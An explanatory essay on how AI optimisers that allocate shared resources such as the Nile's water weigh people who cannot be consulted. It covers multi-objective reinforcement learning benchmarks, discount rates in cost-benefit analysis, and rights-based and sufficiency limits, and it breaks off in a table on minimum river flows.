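# How an AI that optimises a shared resource should weigh people who cannot be consulted

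## What the optimiser does and who is missing from it

Optimisation software searches a set of possible decisions for the one that scores best on a stated goal. Engineers use it to time the release of water from dams and to schedule power stations, and they increasingly combine it with machine learning. When many people share a resource, such as a river, an electricity grid or a national emissions budget, the result helps to settle who gets how much, and when. The operator can ask some of the people affected what they want, but many living people are out of reach, and nobody can ask people who are not yet born, animals or a wetland. An absent party is anyone or anything that a decision affects but that no one can consult about it.

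One way to weigh the interests of people who cannot be consulted is to add up everyone's gains and losses, including theirs. Others are to set limits that the optimiser may not cross, combine interests by a fair rule, appoint someone to speak for the absent, or lay out the trade-offs and let people choose. All five have to start from a piece of software with a goal that somebody wrote down.

### A river in five numbers

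*MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for training AI systems to run dams, with the Nile as one of two test cases. The Nile case uses a river model that Sari (2022) built for a master's thesis at Delft, *Exploring Trade-offs in Reservoir Operations Through Many Objective Optimisation*. It is based on a real dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD), which Ethiopia began building in 2011 on the Blue Nile, the branch that carries about 55 per cent of the river's flow. Ethiopia wants electricity, which reaches only 27 per cent of its people. Sudan and Egypt, downstream, want water for their fields, and Egypt stores its share behind the High Aswan Dam.

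The simulator reduces all this to a state of five numbers: the month and how full each of four reservoirs is, as a fraction of capacity. The dams, going downstream, are the GERD, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and Aswan. MORL4Water's *Nile*, the toolkit's documentation for this case, gives starting volumes that put the GERD at about 13 per cent full and the other three between 70 and 75 per cent.

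A policy is a rule that turns the state into decisions. Once a month it produces four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each dam, which fix how much water to let through. The rest is bookkeeping. Next month's volume in a reservoir equals this month's volume, plus the inflow (net of evaporation and seepage), minus the release:

v(t+1) = v(t) + q(t+1) − r(t+1)

The run begins on 1 January 2025 and lasts 240 months, or twenty years, unless a reservoir runs dry or overflows first.

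What counts as a good run depends on the objective, the quantity or list of quantities that the designers build the system to increase. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, the name for it is the reward. The Nile case has four:

- electricity from the GERD, for Ethiopia (more is better)
- the irrigation deficit in Sudan (less is better)
- the irrigation deficit in Egypt (less is better)
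- the number of months in which the water at Aswan stands high enough to generate power, for Egypt (more is better)

A deficit here is the amount by which the water that arrives falls short of what farms and towns demand. Any surplus counts as zero deficit, so a month when Sudan floods scores the same as a month when it gets exactly enough water. Sari knew that flooding was a major worry for Sudan but left it out because a model with monthly steps is too coarse to capture it.

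Sari drew this list from published work on each country's position; the governments did not negotiate it. Sari then assumed a central authority with full information and control of all four dams.

### Weights, discounting and the Pareto front

Each month yields four rewards, and the software adds up each one over the run:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the first month's reward and E is the average over chance variation, such as in rainfall. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every month of delay. If γ is 0.99, for example, a unit of reward in the last month counts for about 9 per cent of a unit in the first, so discounting already affects how much weight later people get.

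V still has four entries, one for each objective. Ranking two policies requires a utility function that turns these four numbers into one. The simplest is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄. The weights determine how much one party's gain counts against another's loss.

Operators who never write down a weight still imply one when they choose a policy. In Sari's results, the best policy for Egyptian irrigation leaves Egypt short of 3.5 billion cubic metres of water a year. The best policy for Ethiopian power raises that shortfall to 15.8 billion and gives Ethiopia about 3.6 billion more kilowatt-hours a year. If we set aside Sudan and the Aswan level, an operator who prefers Ethiopia's best policy to Egypt's has judged about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of Ethiopian electricity to be worth more than a cubic metre of Egyptian irrigation water.

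Even with equal weights, the designer still affects how much each party counts. The toolkit rescales every reward by a maximum that the designer supplies, because megawatt-hours and months are not otherwise comparable. Doubling one party's maximum halves its influence on the total, just as halving its weight would.

An operator who would rather not commit to weights can ask for the Pareto front, the set of policies under which no party can gain without another losing. These are the policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Multi-objective reinforcement learning aims to find this set. It trains with a separate reward for each objective and usually returns many policies, from which somebody later chooses.

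But the optimiser uses only the listed objectives to decide which policies to discard. Suppose one policy gives up a little hydropower to keep a floodplain wet, while another keeps the hydropower, lets the floodplain dry out and does equally well on every other objective. If no objective covers the floodplain, the first policy is dominated, and the optimiser discards it before anyone has looked at it.

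### What the benchmark found

Osika and colleagues gave four methods 48 hours of computing each on the Nile case and repeated the exercise with five random seeds, the starting points for a program's random choices. GPI-LS, PCN and CAPQL are general-purpose algorithms for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The fourth method, EMODPS, comes from water engineering. It treats a policy as a formula with adjustable numbers (164 of them in Sari's version), simulates twenty years under each candidate policy, keeps the good ones and generates variations on them.

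| Method | Policies returned | Coverage (hypervolume, % of EMODPS) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 845 | 100 | 61.6 |
| PCN | 52 | 28 | 28.4 |
| CAPQL | 31 | 20 | 28.5 |
| GPI-LS | 28 | 90 | 58.7 |

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes lies between the returned policies and a worst-case reference point, so a larger value means a better and broader set of policies. Expected utility is the average score users would get from that set if their weights varied.

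The number of policies an algorithm returns is a poor guide to how good a choice they offer. GPI-LS returned the fewest and came close to EMODPS on both measures. PCN returned nearly twice as many but covered less than a third of the range of trade-offs. It did badly on the Aswan objective, and its policies landed in opposite regions of the trade-off depending on the random seed. CAPQL's policies clustered at the extremes. An Egyptian minister who saw only PCN's 52 policies might well conclude that keeping the water at Aswan high requires giving up more than it really does.

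GPI-LS is limited too, because it assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. For example, three policies might give two parties (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two dominates (4, 4), so it belongs on the Pareto front. But for any weights that add up to one, (4, 4) scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. A method that searches by weighted sums may therefore leave out (4, 4), the policy many negotiators would choose.

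The counts also differ between versions of the benchmark. An earlier version, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025), ran each method for a fixed number of steps, set by when its results seemed to settle. EMODPS produced 327 policies, PCN 51, GPI-LS 41 and CAPQL 9. In that version, GPI-LS covered 68 per cent of the baseline. The set of options therefore depends on the search method as well as on the river.

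The toolkit's other case, the Susquehanna in the eastern United States, has six objectives, and there the best general-purpose algorithm reached only 18 per cent of the baseline's hypervolume. This matters for absent parties because the obvious way to include them is to give them an objective, and a version of the Nile with one for every affected group would have far more than six. Osika and colleagues read the result as a sign that current algorithms scale poorly. The extra objectives may not explain the whole drop, though, because the two rivers differ in other ways (decisions on the Susquehanna come every four hours, over a single year).

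### Who has no column

Sari counts more than 257 million people in the Nile basin, spread across 11 countries, while Osika and colleagues count ten countries. The model includes objectives for only three of them: Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. It represents the countries upstream on the White Nile, which supplies about a third of the water, only as a monthly inflow. If farmers around Lake Victoria took more water, the inflow at the junction would fall, and the optimiser would adjust the dams to suit the three countries with objectives.

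People who live after December 2044 have no column either. Every objective is a total or an average over the 240 months, so the model gives no weight to anything that happens later and no value to water left behind the dams at the end. Sari chose twenty years as the shortest span that covers the filling of the GERD and some of its operation afterwards. That is a sensible reason in a study of a dam, but it has nothing to do with how long people will depend on the river.

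The effect also appears within the run. Under the policy that is best for Egyptian irrigation, the level at Aswan falls steadily over the two decades as demand grows. In Sari's harshest scenario, with fast-growing demand and low inflows, policies that minimise the total deficit tend to leave a period of shortage near the end, when the reservoirs have no water left to release. Sari has demand growing with population at 2.12 per cent a year, so children born during the run count as demand for water, but only within the twenty years.

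Sari left out ecosystems for lack of data on the minimum flows that the river's ecology needs. The method can include them, as the Susquehanna case shows. A federal regulator there had already set minimum flows to protect fish, so one of the six objectives could measure the shortfall against them.

National totals also conceal the interests of some people inside the three countries. Some Sudanese farmers plant on land soaked by the annual flood, and steadier releases from the GERD are likely to hurt them. Sari names them as a group the model does not represent. The simulator adds five Sudanese irrigation districts into one deficit, so adequate supply in four can hide a severe shortage in the fifth. The Ethiopian total does not show whether the new electricity reaches the unconnected majority.

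An optimiser's objectives can also leave out bad months. Two of the six objectives in Sari's model tracked the deficit in unusually bad months (the 90th percentile), one for Egypt and one for Sudan. Osika and colleagues kept the totals but dropped these two. In normal conditions this makes little difference to Egypt, because its yearly and bad-month deficits rise and fall together across policies (a correlation of 0.93). In the harshest scenario the correlation is −0.09, so a policy chosen for its yearly total no longer protects farmers who could lose their crop in one bad summer.

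### Three decisions a designer cannot hand over

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) sorts choices like these into three kinds. Standing concerns who counts, whether in the objective or in the procedure that sets it. (Legal standing, the right to bring a case to court, is narrower.) Measurement concerns how the designer learns what each of them values. Aggregation concerns how to combine those values into a single view that can guide a machine, and the possible rules for combining them differ a good deal.

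Baum argues against the hope that an AI could learn its ethics from society and so spare its designers the trouble of choosing them. Any process for working out who should count needs participants and a method before it can begin, and someone has to choose both. Baum compares this to the vote, which women in the United States first got when men voted to give it to them. The AI might later reconsider who counts, but how it does so depends on how its designers set it up, so they cannot "let the AI figure it out". In Baum's view, designers who give the AI a fixed ethical theory still have to decide who counts. If they program it to maximise welfare, for example, they must say whether that includes the welfare of future people.

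It is just as hard to avoid deciding how to measure what people want. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount later gains and losses. The yearly rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Some of that spread came from differences in what people were valuing, but much of it apparently came from how researchers measured the rates. An instruction to "do what people want" therefore leaves the choice of discount rate almost entirely open.

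On the Nile, the designers gave standing to three governments and measured outcomes in cubic metres, months and megawatt-hours. They aggregated within each country by simple addition before the software ran. The software doesn't aggregate between the objectives, but returns a Pareto front and leaves the final choice to others.

The argument proves that somebody must make a first choice, but not that the choice has to last. The suffrage example suggests that it doesn't, because an all-male electorate eventually extended the vote to women. A designer could reasonably answer Baum by starting with a rough list and building in a way to extend it. The trouble is that women could campaign for the vote, while some absent parties will never be able to press a claim to be included.

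### Why they cannot be asked

Living people are the easiest case, because the obstacles to including them are distance, cost or politics. Someone could in principle ask the farmers around Lake Victoria. Ethiopia was once left out too. It was not a party to the 1959 treaty between Egypt and Sudan, which gave Egypt three-quarters of the river's flow and Sudan one-quarter. Ethiopia arguably has an objective in the simulator today because it built a dam that downstream countries could not ignore.

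Future people do not yet have views to survey or behaviour to observe. Baum adds that relying on the goodwill of living people to protect them is risky, since studies of time preference typically find that people value future generations less than their own. Unless future people are given standing from the outset, a system that learns its values from people alive today would probably give them little consideration.

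Animals exist now, and many of them plainly want things. They cannot answer questions, but researchers can observe their behaviour and scan their brains. According to Baum, the difficulty is interpreting this evidence, because a designer who does not know what it is like to be a frog has to make sweeping assumptions to infer its interests from its behaviour.

The doubt is greater for an ecosystem such as a wetland, which has no brain and may have no point of view to discover. Someone who values the wetland for its own sake can still want it to count. But a human then has to judge what would be good for it, and that judgement will partly reflect their own idea of a healthy wetland.

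Baum thinks the only option for everyone who cannot answer may be a stand-in, which could be a person, office or model that represents them. But someone must still choose the stand-in and decide how to find out its views.

### What AI runs today

The Nile policies and the central authority that would carry them out exist only in simulation. EMODPS has been used in water planning for about a decade, according to Osika and colleagues, but producing a simulated plan is still some way from controlling a sluice gate. Public accounts from dam operators or emissions regulators of how they use AI are hard to find, though grid operators have disclosed more.

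Mainzer (2025), who heads the California Independent System Operator, describes a pilot there in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. The operator balances most of the state's grid, and in the pilot large language models help staff manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that in July 2025 the operator was still testing the pilot's four AI agents one at a time, because AI systems can hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently.

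A year later the system was in daily use. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it processes more than 500 next-day outage requests each night in under eight minutes, before human reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro's account is favourable, as one would expect from an executive at OATI, the company that supplies the software, but the figures come from a presentation by the grid operator.

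Checking maintenance requests is a smaller job than dividing a river among countries, and it seems fairly typical of how the power industry uses AI. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy's review of AI in grid operations, finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and system planning. It is still limited in real-time autonomous control, where utilities worry about security, regulation and operational risk. This suggests that AI on grids mostly gives advice, which a human operator then acts on.

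## First view: add up everyone's costs and benefits

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to choose between options like the Nile policies. They convert every effect of each option into money, reduce the value of later effects by a yearly percentage called the discount rate, and pick the option with the largest net total. *The Green Book* (2013), published by HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, sets out the official British version and was last updated on 28 October 2026. Government departments must follow it when they propose significant public spending.

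Supporters of the method argue first that it includes people who take no part in the decision. A hearing on a dam draws the irrigation company that stands to lose millions, but few of the households that would lose five dollars each. If a million households would each lose five dollars, an analyst counts a loss of five million dollars, whether or not any of them attend. The analyst can also include people who could never attend, by entering the flood damage expected in 2080 without knowing who will suffer it.

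Adding up costs and benefits also makes explicit the rate at which one good is traded for another, which gives the losing side something to challenge. The choice of a Nile policy only implied such a rate, 0.3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of water.

Adding up everyone's costs and benefits also helps avoid waste. Suppose a river authority has 10 million dollars to spend on either a levee that prevents 12 million dollars of damage or canal repairs that prevent 40 million. The levee is worth its cost and people living nearby will campaign for it, but building it means giving up 40 million dollars' worth of protection elsewhere. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for HM Treasury, makes a similar point about the discount rate. Departments have fixed budgets, so a new rate that favours some projects must count against others. Water involves the same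 trade-off, because nobody can use a cubic metre today if the operator is saving it for 2040.

### What people would pay

The method measures benefits by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to gain something or avoid losing it. Economists infer it from market prices where they can. Otherwise they use surveys or behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near clean water.

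In the earlier Nile comparison, moving from the best policy for Egyptian irrigation to the best one for Ethiopian power yields about 3.6 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year and leaves Egypt with 12.3 billion fewer cubic metres of water. If Ethiopian users would pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (an invented price), the extra power is worth 180 million dollars to them. Leaving Sudan and the Aswan level aside again, the benefits exceed the costs as long as a cubic metre of water is worth less than about 1.5 cents to Egyptian farmers.

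A positive sum means that Ethiopia could pay Egypt for its loss and still be better off. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A project passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do.

The usual defence of this view is that governments make many decisions, and people who lose from one will probably gain from another. If they don't, taxes and welfare payments can compensate them at a lower cost than building a worse dam. This is reasonable within one country that has a working tax system. It is much weaker on the Nile, where no tax authority covers both Ethiopia and Egypt, and it doesn't apply to fish, which can't be compensated through taxes or welfare payments.

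The sum normally includes animals and ecosystems only through their value to people. A floodplain counts for whatever people would pay to fish in it, farm beside it or simply know that it exists. The sum may also exclude effects in other countries. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that US guidance issued in 2023 explained when agencies could consider effects abroad. Someone therefore has to decide who counts as "everyone affected" before adding up the costs and benefits.

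### When a poor person's dollar counts for more

Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A poor household may offer less for its first electric light than a hotel offers to heat its pool. Distributional weights correct for this by counting a poor person's dollar for more. A standard formula is:

weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, which makes that dollar worth about 2.4 times as much.

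Weighting gains by income can change the result for the Nile. If the Ethiopian users had half the income of the Egyptian farmers, their gain would count 2.4 times as much, and the break-even price of water would rise from about 1.5 cents to 3.5 cents. But the extra weight is justified only if the electricity reaches poor households rather than factories and richer parts of Addis Ababa.

Freeman and Groom argue that British departments have used such weights inconsistently and should use them routinely. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 Green Book partly because it encourages their use more strongly.

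### Where the discount rate comes from

The same reasoning about rich and poor explains much of the discount rate. Its standard formula, the Ramsey rule, takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. The derivation starts from total welfare over time:

W = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+δ) + u(c₂)/(1+δ)² + …

Here c is what an average person consumes in a given year, u(c) is the welfare they get from it, and δ (delta) is the rate at which the formula marks down later welfare. Now suppose that people give up one dollar this year in return for X dollars next year. The welfare they lose is u′(c₀), the value of one more dollar at today's level of consumption. The welfare they gain is X × u′(c₁)/(1+δ). The trade breaks even when:

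X = (1+δ) × u′(c₀)/u′(c₁)

If an extra dollar loses value at the rate η, then u′(c) = c^(−η). If consumption grows by a fraction g, then c₁ = (1+g)c₀. Putting these in gives:

X = (1+δ)(1+g)^η

For small percentages this is very close to 1 + δ + ηg. The discount rate r is the extra return that makes the trade worthwhile, so:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference. It counts welfare for less only because it comes later, and philosophers have long disputed whether that is fair. The second term, ηg, measures how much less an extra dollar will do for people in 2100 than for us if they are richer than we are.

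The second term can also increase the weight given to future people. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, with δ at 0.5 per cent and η at 1.25, the discount rate would be minus 0.75 per cent, so a dollar of future damage would count for more than a dollar of damage today.

But g is an average. If a farmer's grandchildren will be no richer than she is, using g still discounts their losses as if they would share in national growth. Freeman and Groom suggest distributional weights that change over time as regions catch up or fall behind, where the extra work is justified.

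### A million dollars of damage in a century

The present value of a future sum is the sum divided by (1+r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years. A million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about 249,000 dollars today at 1.4 per cent, but about 4,700 at 5.5 per cent. Someone using the lower rate would spend 53 times as much to prevent it.

Both rates come from a dispute about climate change. A 2006 review for the UK government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, set δ at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3 per cent, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent for δ and 2 for η in the 2007 version of DICE, his joint model of the economy and the climate. With growth of about 2 per cent, that gives 5.5 per cent. Growth slows over time in DICE and the rate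 falls with it, so a flat 5.5 per cent for a whole century exaggerates how heavily Nordhaus discounted the future.

Different views about how rich future people will be and how much that matters account for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. Pure time preference accounts for only the other 1.4, though people often describe the disagreement as one about impatience.

Nordhaus chose his values to match the returns that investors actually earn, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Someone who invests 4,700 dollars at 5.5 per cent will have about a million in 100 years, enough to pay for the damage. If preventing the damage would cost 50,000 dollars, investing that money instead would leave future people with more than 10 million, and they would surely prefer that to having the damage prevented.

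But somebody has to set up the fund, and four generations have to leave it alone. Otherwise future people get the damage without the money. This is the Kaldor-Hicks problem again, except that here the losers cannot complain if they are not paid.

### What experts recommend

Specialists disagree much less than Stern and Nordhaus did. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists. Their median long-term rate for a risk-free project was 2 per cent, and over three-quarters of them found that figure acceptable. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) extended the survey to philosophers who work on discounting, and as a group they also strongly supported 2 per cent. When the researchers put the experts' views on the components of the rate into a recent version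 of DICE, the results supported emissions paths in line with the United Nations climate targets.

Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. People who specialise in discounting may also view it more favourably than other philosophers do. Philosophers and economists agree more on the total than on its components, and Nesje and colleagues found important differences over how to account for ethics between generations when evaluating climate policy.

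Freeman and Groom, who helped to run both surveys, carried out another in early 2026 for the UK review. They asked respondents to give a value for each part of the Ramsey rule and full discount rates over 10, 50 and 100 years. The results were consistent with a risk-free rate of 2 per cent, and most respondents wanted lower rates for the distant future. This survey is weaker evidence of what experts think, because anyone could answer it and Freeman and Groom advertised it on social media as well as through universities.

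### The rates governments use

The UK has just lowered its discount rate. Until October 2026, the Green Book used 3.5 per cent, made up of 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growing wealth (with η at 1) and 1 for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3 per cent for effects more than 30 years away and 2.5 per cent for those more than 75 years away, as HM Treasury explained when it commissioned the review.

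Freeman and Groom found the growth figure out of date because it was the average for 1949 to 1999. They recommended 1.5 per cent growth and an η of 1.25, and kept δ at 0.5. They then subtracted half a percentage point because the prospect of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. That gives 1.875 per cent, which they rounded to 2 after comparing it with survey answers, foreign practice and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds. Adding 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project brings the rate to 3 per cent.

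The University of York (2026) reports that the government adopted this headline rate in the autumn budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

The recommended discount rate also declines over time, to 2.5 per cent after 30 years and 2.25 per cent after 75, because future growth is uncertain. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, a million dollars in a century is worth about 370,000 today at 1 per cent and 7,600 at 5 per cent, an average of about 189,000. A single rate of 1.7 per cent would give the same value. That is well below the 3 per cent midpoint because nearly all the value comes from the low-growth future.

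Freeman and Groom recommend a separate schedule, starting at 1.5 per cent, for projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. Under that schedule, the million dollars would be worth more than at Stern's rate.

| Discount rate | Used or recommended by | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | Freeman and Groom, for protection against disasters | $339,000 |
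| 1.4% | Stern | $249,000 |
| 2% | Median in Drupp and colleagues' survey | $138,000 |
| 3%, falling to 2.25% | Freeman and Groom, for standard projects | $78,000 |
| 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | UK until October 2026 | $51,000 |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus, if held constant | $4,700 |

American policy, by contrast, has returned to higher discount rates. In November 2023 the White House budget office lowered the default rate to 2 per cent. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it had proposed 1.7 per cent in the draft. The office also recommended distributional weights. In early 2025, Executive Order 14192 restored the 2003 guidance, which uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, the million dollars is worth about 1,200 dollars.

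The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how this affected COBRA, a program the Environmental Protection Agency uses to value cleaner air. Nearly ten months after the order, the program still had a default rate of 2 per cent, and the agency was telling staff to type in the new rates by hand. The weight an analysis gave to future people could therefore depend on whether someone remembered to change the default.

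Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent can more than double the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide, according to *Circular A-4: Practical Advances in Discounting for Policy Decisions*. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* reports that US values have ranged from 42 to 190 dollars a ton. The Trump administration has now told agencies to leave climate damage out of their analyses unless the law requires it.

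Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, gives the official objections to the estimate, which include "logical deficiencies" and a lack of any foundation in legislation. But leaving the harm out replaces the estimate with zero, because an effect with no price adds nothing to the sum.

The UK starts from its emissions targets instead and works out what it would cost to meet them. The result is a shadow price, which is how much an objective would improve if a limit were loosened by one unit. The government's central values, published in 2021, rise from £241 a tonne for emissions in 2020 to £378 in 2050, in 2020 prices. This method depends much less on the discount rate, but it relies on somebody having chosen the right target.

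### From a sum to a controller

To use cost-benefit analysis on the Nile dams, a designer would replace the four monthly rewards with one:

R = w₁(B₁ − C₁) + w₂(B₂ − C₂) + …

B and C are each party's benefits and costs for the month, measured in money, and w is that party's distributional weight. The discount factor, γ, is 1/(1+r) for yearly decisions, where r is the annual discount rate, and the twelfth root of that for monthly ones. An annual rate of 3 per cent gives a monthly γ of about 0.9975.

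The discount rate is easy to get badly wrong. Reinforcement learning software often comes with the discount factor γ set to 0.99 because that value helps training settle. With monthly steps, this is a discount rate of 12.8 per cent a year, far above any in the table, and a million dollars of damage in a century would be worth less than six dollars today. With a decision every four hours, as on the Susquehanna, the same setting makes even next year's harvest practically worthless.

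The software then looks for a policy that satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

The value of a state s, such as a set of reservoir levels in June, is this month's reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′, under the action a (here, the water releases) that makes this total largest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two ways to calculate these values. Dynamic programming works through all the states using a known model of how each leads to the next, while reinforcement learning estimates the values from sampled experience.

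People who will depend on the river later count only through V(s′). One more cubic metre in the reservoir raises V(s′) by the shadow price of stored water. The controller should release water until its value today falls to γ times that price. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and ignoring evaporation, it would save water for a drought ten years away if the water would be worth at least 1.3 times as much then. With a monthly γ of 0.99, the water would have to be worth 3.3 times as much. The designer would also have to add a final reward for the water left behind the dams when the run ends.

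The same discount factor, γ, applies to everything in the reward, including nature. If wetlands become scarcer while people get richer, the designer has to account for this in the prices. Freeman and Groom recommend that the value of ecosystem services should rise with incomes by default. Suppose a wetland provides services worth a million dollars a year at today's prices. At a flat discount rate of 3 per cent, losing one year of those services a century from now would count for about 52,000 dollars. If their value grew by 1.5 per cent a year, the same loss would count for about 231,000 dollars.

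An official who uses cost-benefit analysis can still overrule it. When HM Treasury announced its new Green Book, it warned against treating benefit-cost ratios as "a crude pass/fail test" and promised ministers a more rounded assessment. A controller that sets the releases itself acts only on the sum. Its builders may not question the prices either, since engineers typically take the objective as given, as Rawat observes, while economists put much of their effort into estimating it. If an economist underprices a wetland, that price could therefore end up in the reward without anyone checking it again, and a powerful optimiser may make the error much more harmful.

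Freeman and Groom would stop using a standard discount rate beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound over time. For projects that span generations, they also want analysts to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A dam operator could publish the same figures for each party before running the software.

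## Second view: set limits the optimiser may not cross

Cost-benefit analysis can favour emptying a river. If farms gain more from the water than fishing villages downstream lose, the total is positive even when the villages lose everything they live on. Distributional weights and a lower discount rate make this result rarer, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the loss. Supporters of the second view hold that people who cannot be consulted have some entitlements that no sum of present benefits may override. They argue that the designer should turn these entitlements into limits and let the software optimise only within them.

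### Rights

Caney (2008) defends this approach to climate change as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. Caney argues that climate change threatens human rights, and rejects five arguments for discounting those rights over time. Most people already think of living people's rights this way. A factory may not poison a village well just because its profits exceed the villagers' medical bills.

People who do not exist yet can less clearly have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes two theories that give different answers. Under the will theory, a person holds a right against someone only if they can demand or waive what they are owed, and nobody born in 2150 can demand or waive anything from us. Under the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests whether or not the holder can invoke it. The interest theory fits better with the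 common belief that babies have rights.

Düvel and Schmidt (2026) argue that future people will have rights once they exist, and that we can already damage the interests those rights will protect. Someone who buries leaking drums of waste today can poison a child born in thirty years. They also argue that a policy is legitimate only if everyone it affects could reasonably accept it, and that future people could hardly accept the violation of their basic rights.

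Their third argument, which they believe is new, starts from the right to have children. People can properly exercise this right only if their children will also have basic rights. Those include the right to have children, so the protection extends to every later generation. This argument seems the weakest of the three, because a sceptic can deny that a right to have children includes any guarantee about the children's lives.

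Düvel and Schmidt think that if future people have basic rights, many living people should accept considerable economic losses to protect the basic rights of a smaller number of future people. Only a few things could justify refusing, such as the basic rights of the living. They don't consider harm to animals and ecosystems unless it also affects people, so a limit that protects fish for their own sake needs a different argument.

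### Enough for everyone

A limit can also rest on sufficiency, the idea that it matters most that everyone has enough. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Suppose an operator can give water either to one household that has too little or to a thousand that already have plenty. On the weak version, the poor household's gain counts for more, but the thousand households' gains can outweigh it if they are large enough. The strong version never allows this, because it forbids trade-offs between people who have too little and people who have enough.

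The philosopher Richard Arneson and others object that any such threshold is arbitrary, because it seems odd that lifting someone from just below the line to just above it should change the verdict so much. Meyer and Roser accept that, among people alive at the same time, it is plausible to give people more priority the worse off they are. But they defend a threshold between generations, partly because it helps explain how we can harm people whose existence depends on our choices.

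They also suggest drawing the line between needs and wishes. A person needs something if they would be badly off without it. This distinction is hard to apply to well-being in general but probably easier to apply to water, since a designer can estimate how much a household needs for drinking, cooking and washing.

### Nature that money cannot replace

The case for Nordhaus's discount rate assumed that a large enough investment fund could make up for climate damage. The economists Robert Solow and John Hartwick worked out a general version of this idea in the 1970s. If a society invests everything it earns from using up a natural resource in machines, buildings and knowledge, its consumption never has to fall. But this works only if those investments can substitute for the resource.

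Supporters of strong sustainability deny that human-made assets can always replace natural ones. Herman Daly, an American ecological economist, gave the example of fishing. The catch once depended on the number of boats, but in many places it now depends on the number of fish left, so building more boats does not help. Weak sustainability requires only that the total value of natural and human-made assets does not fall, while strong sustainability also sets a separate floor for natural assets that have no substitute.

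Vasconcellos Oliveira, in *Irreplaceable Goods*, links this to sufficiency, arguing that even a minimal level of future well-being cannot be reached without the core principles of sustainability. A designer still has to work out what is irreplaceable. A desalination plant can replace the Nile water that a coastal town drinks, though at a high price, but not a floodplain where fish spawn. This is a reason to set a minimum for the floodplain, but not to fix every use of the river at its present level.

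### A minimum flow and its price

Suppose a dam operator has 100 million cubic metres of water to divide this month between farms and the river below the dam, where villages depend on fishing. The first cubic metre is worth 2 cents to the farms, and the value of each additional one falls steadily to zero at 100 million. If the farms receive x million cubic metres, one more cubic metre is worth 2 − 0.02x cents to them.

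An optimiser that counts only farm income gives the farms all the water. The designer therefore adds a minimum flow of 30 million:

maximise B(x) subject to 100 − x ≥ 30

B(x) is the total benefit to the farms. They now receive 70 million cubic metres, and their benefit falls from 1 million dollars to 910,000. To find the price of the limit, we add it to the objective with a multiplier, λ (lambda):

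L = B(x) + λ(100 − x − 30)

At the best value of x, a tiny change in x makes no difference to L, so λ equals the value to the farms of one more cubic metre, which is 2 − 0.02 × 70, or 0.6 cents. This is the limit's shadow price, the amount the farms would gain if the operator lowered the minimum flow by one cubic metre.

An operator with no minimum flow who simply valued river water at 0.6 cents would divide the water in the same way. The limit therefore implies a weight, even though its supporters wanted to avoid weighing the river against the farms. But the two methods give different results when the amount of water changes:

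| Water available (million m³) | Farms / river with a minimum flow of 30 | Shadow price of the minimum | Farms / river with a fixed price of 0.6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100 / 40 | 0 | 70 / 70 |
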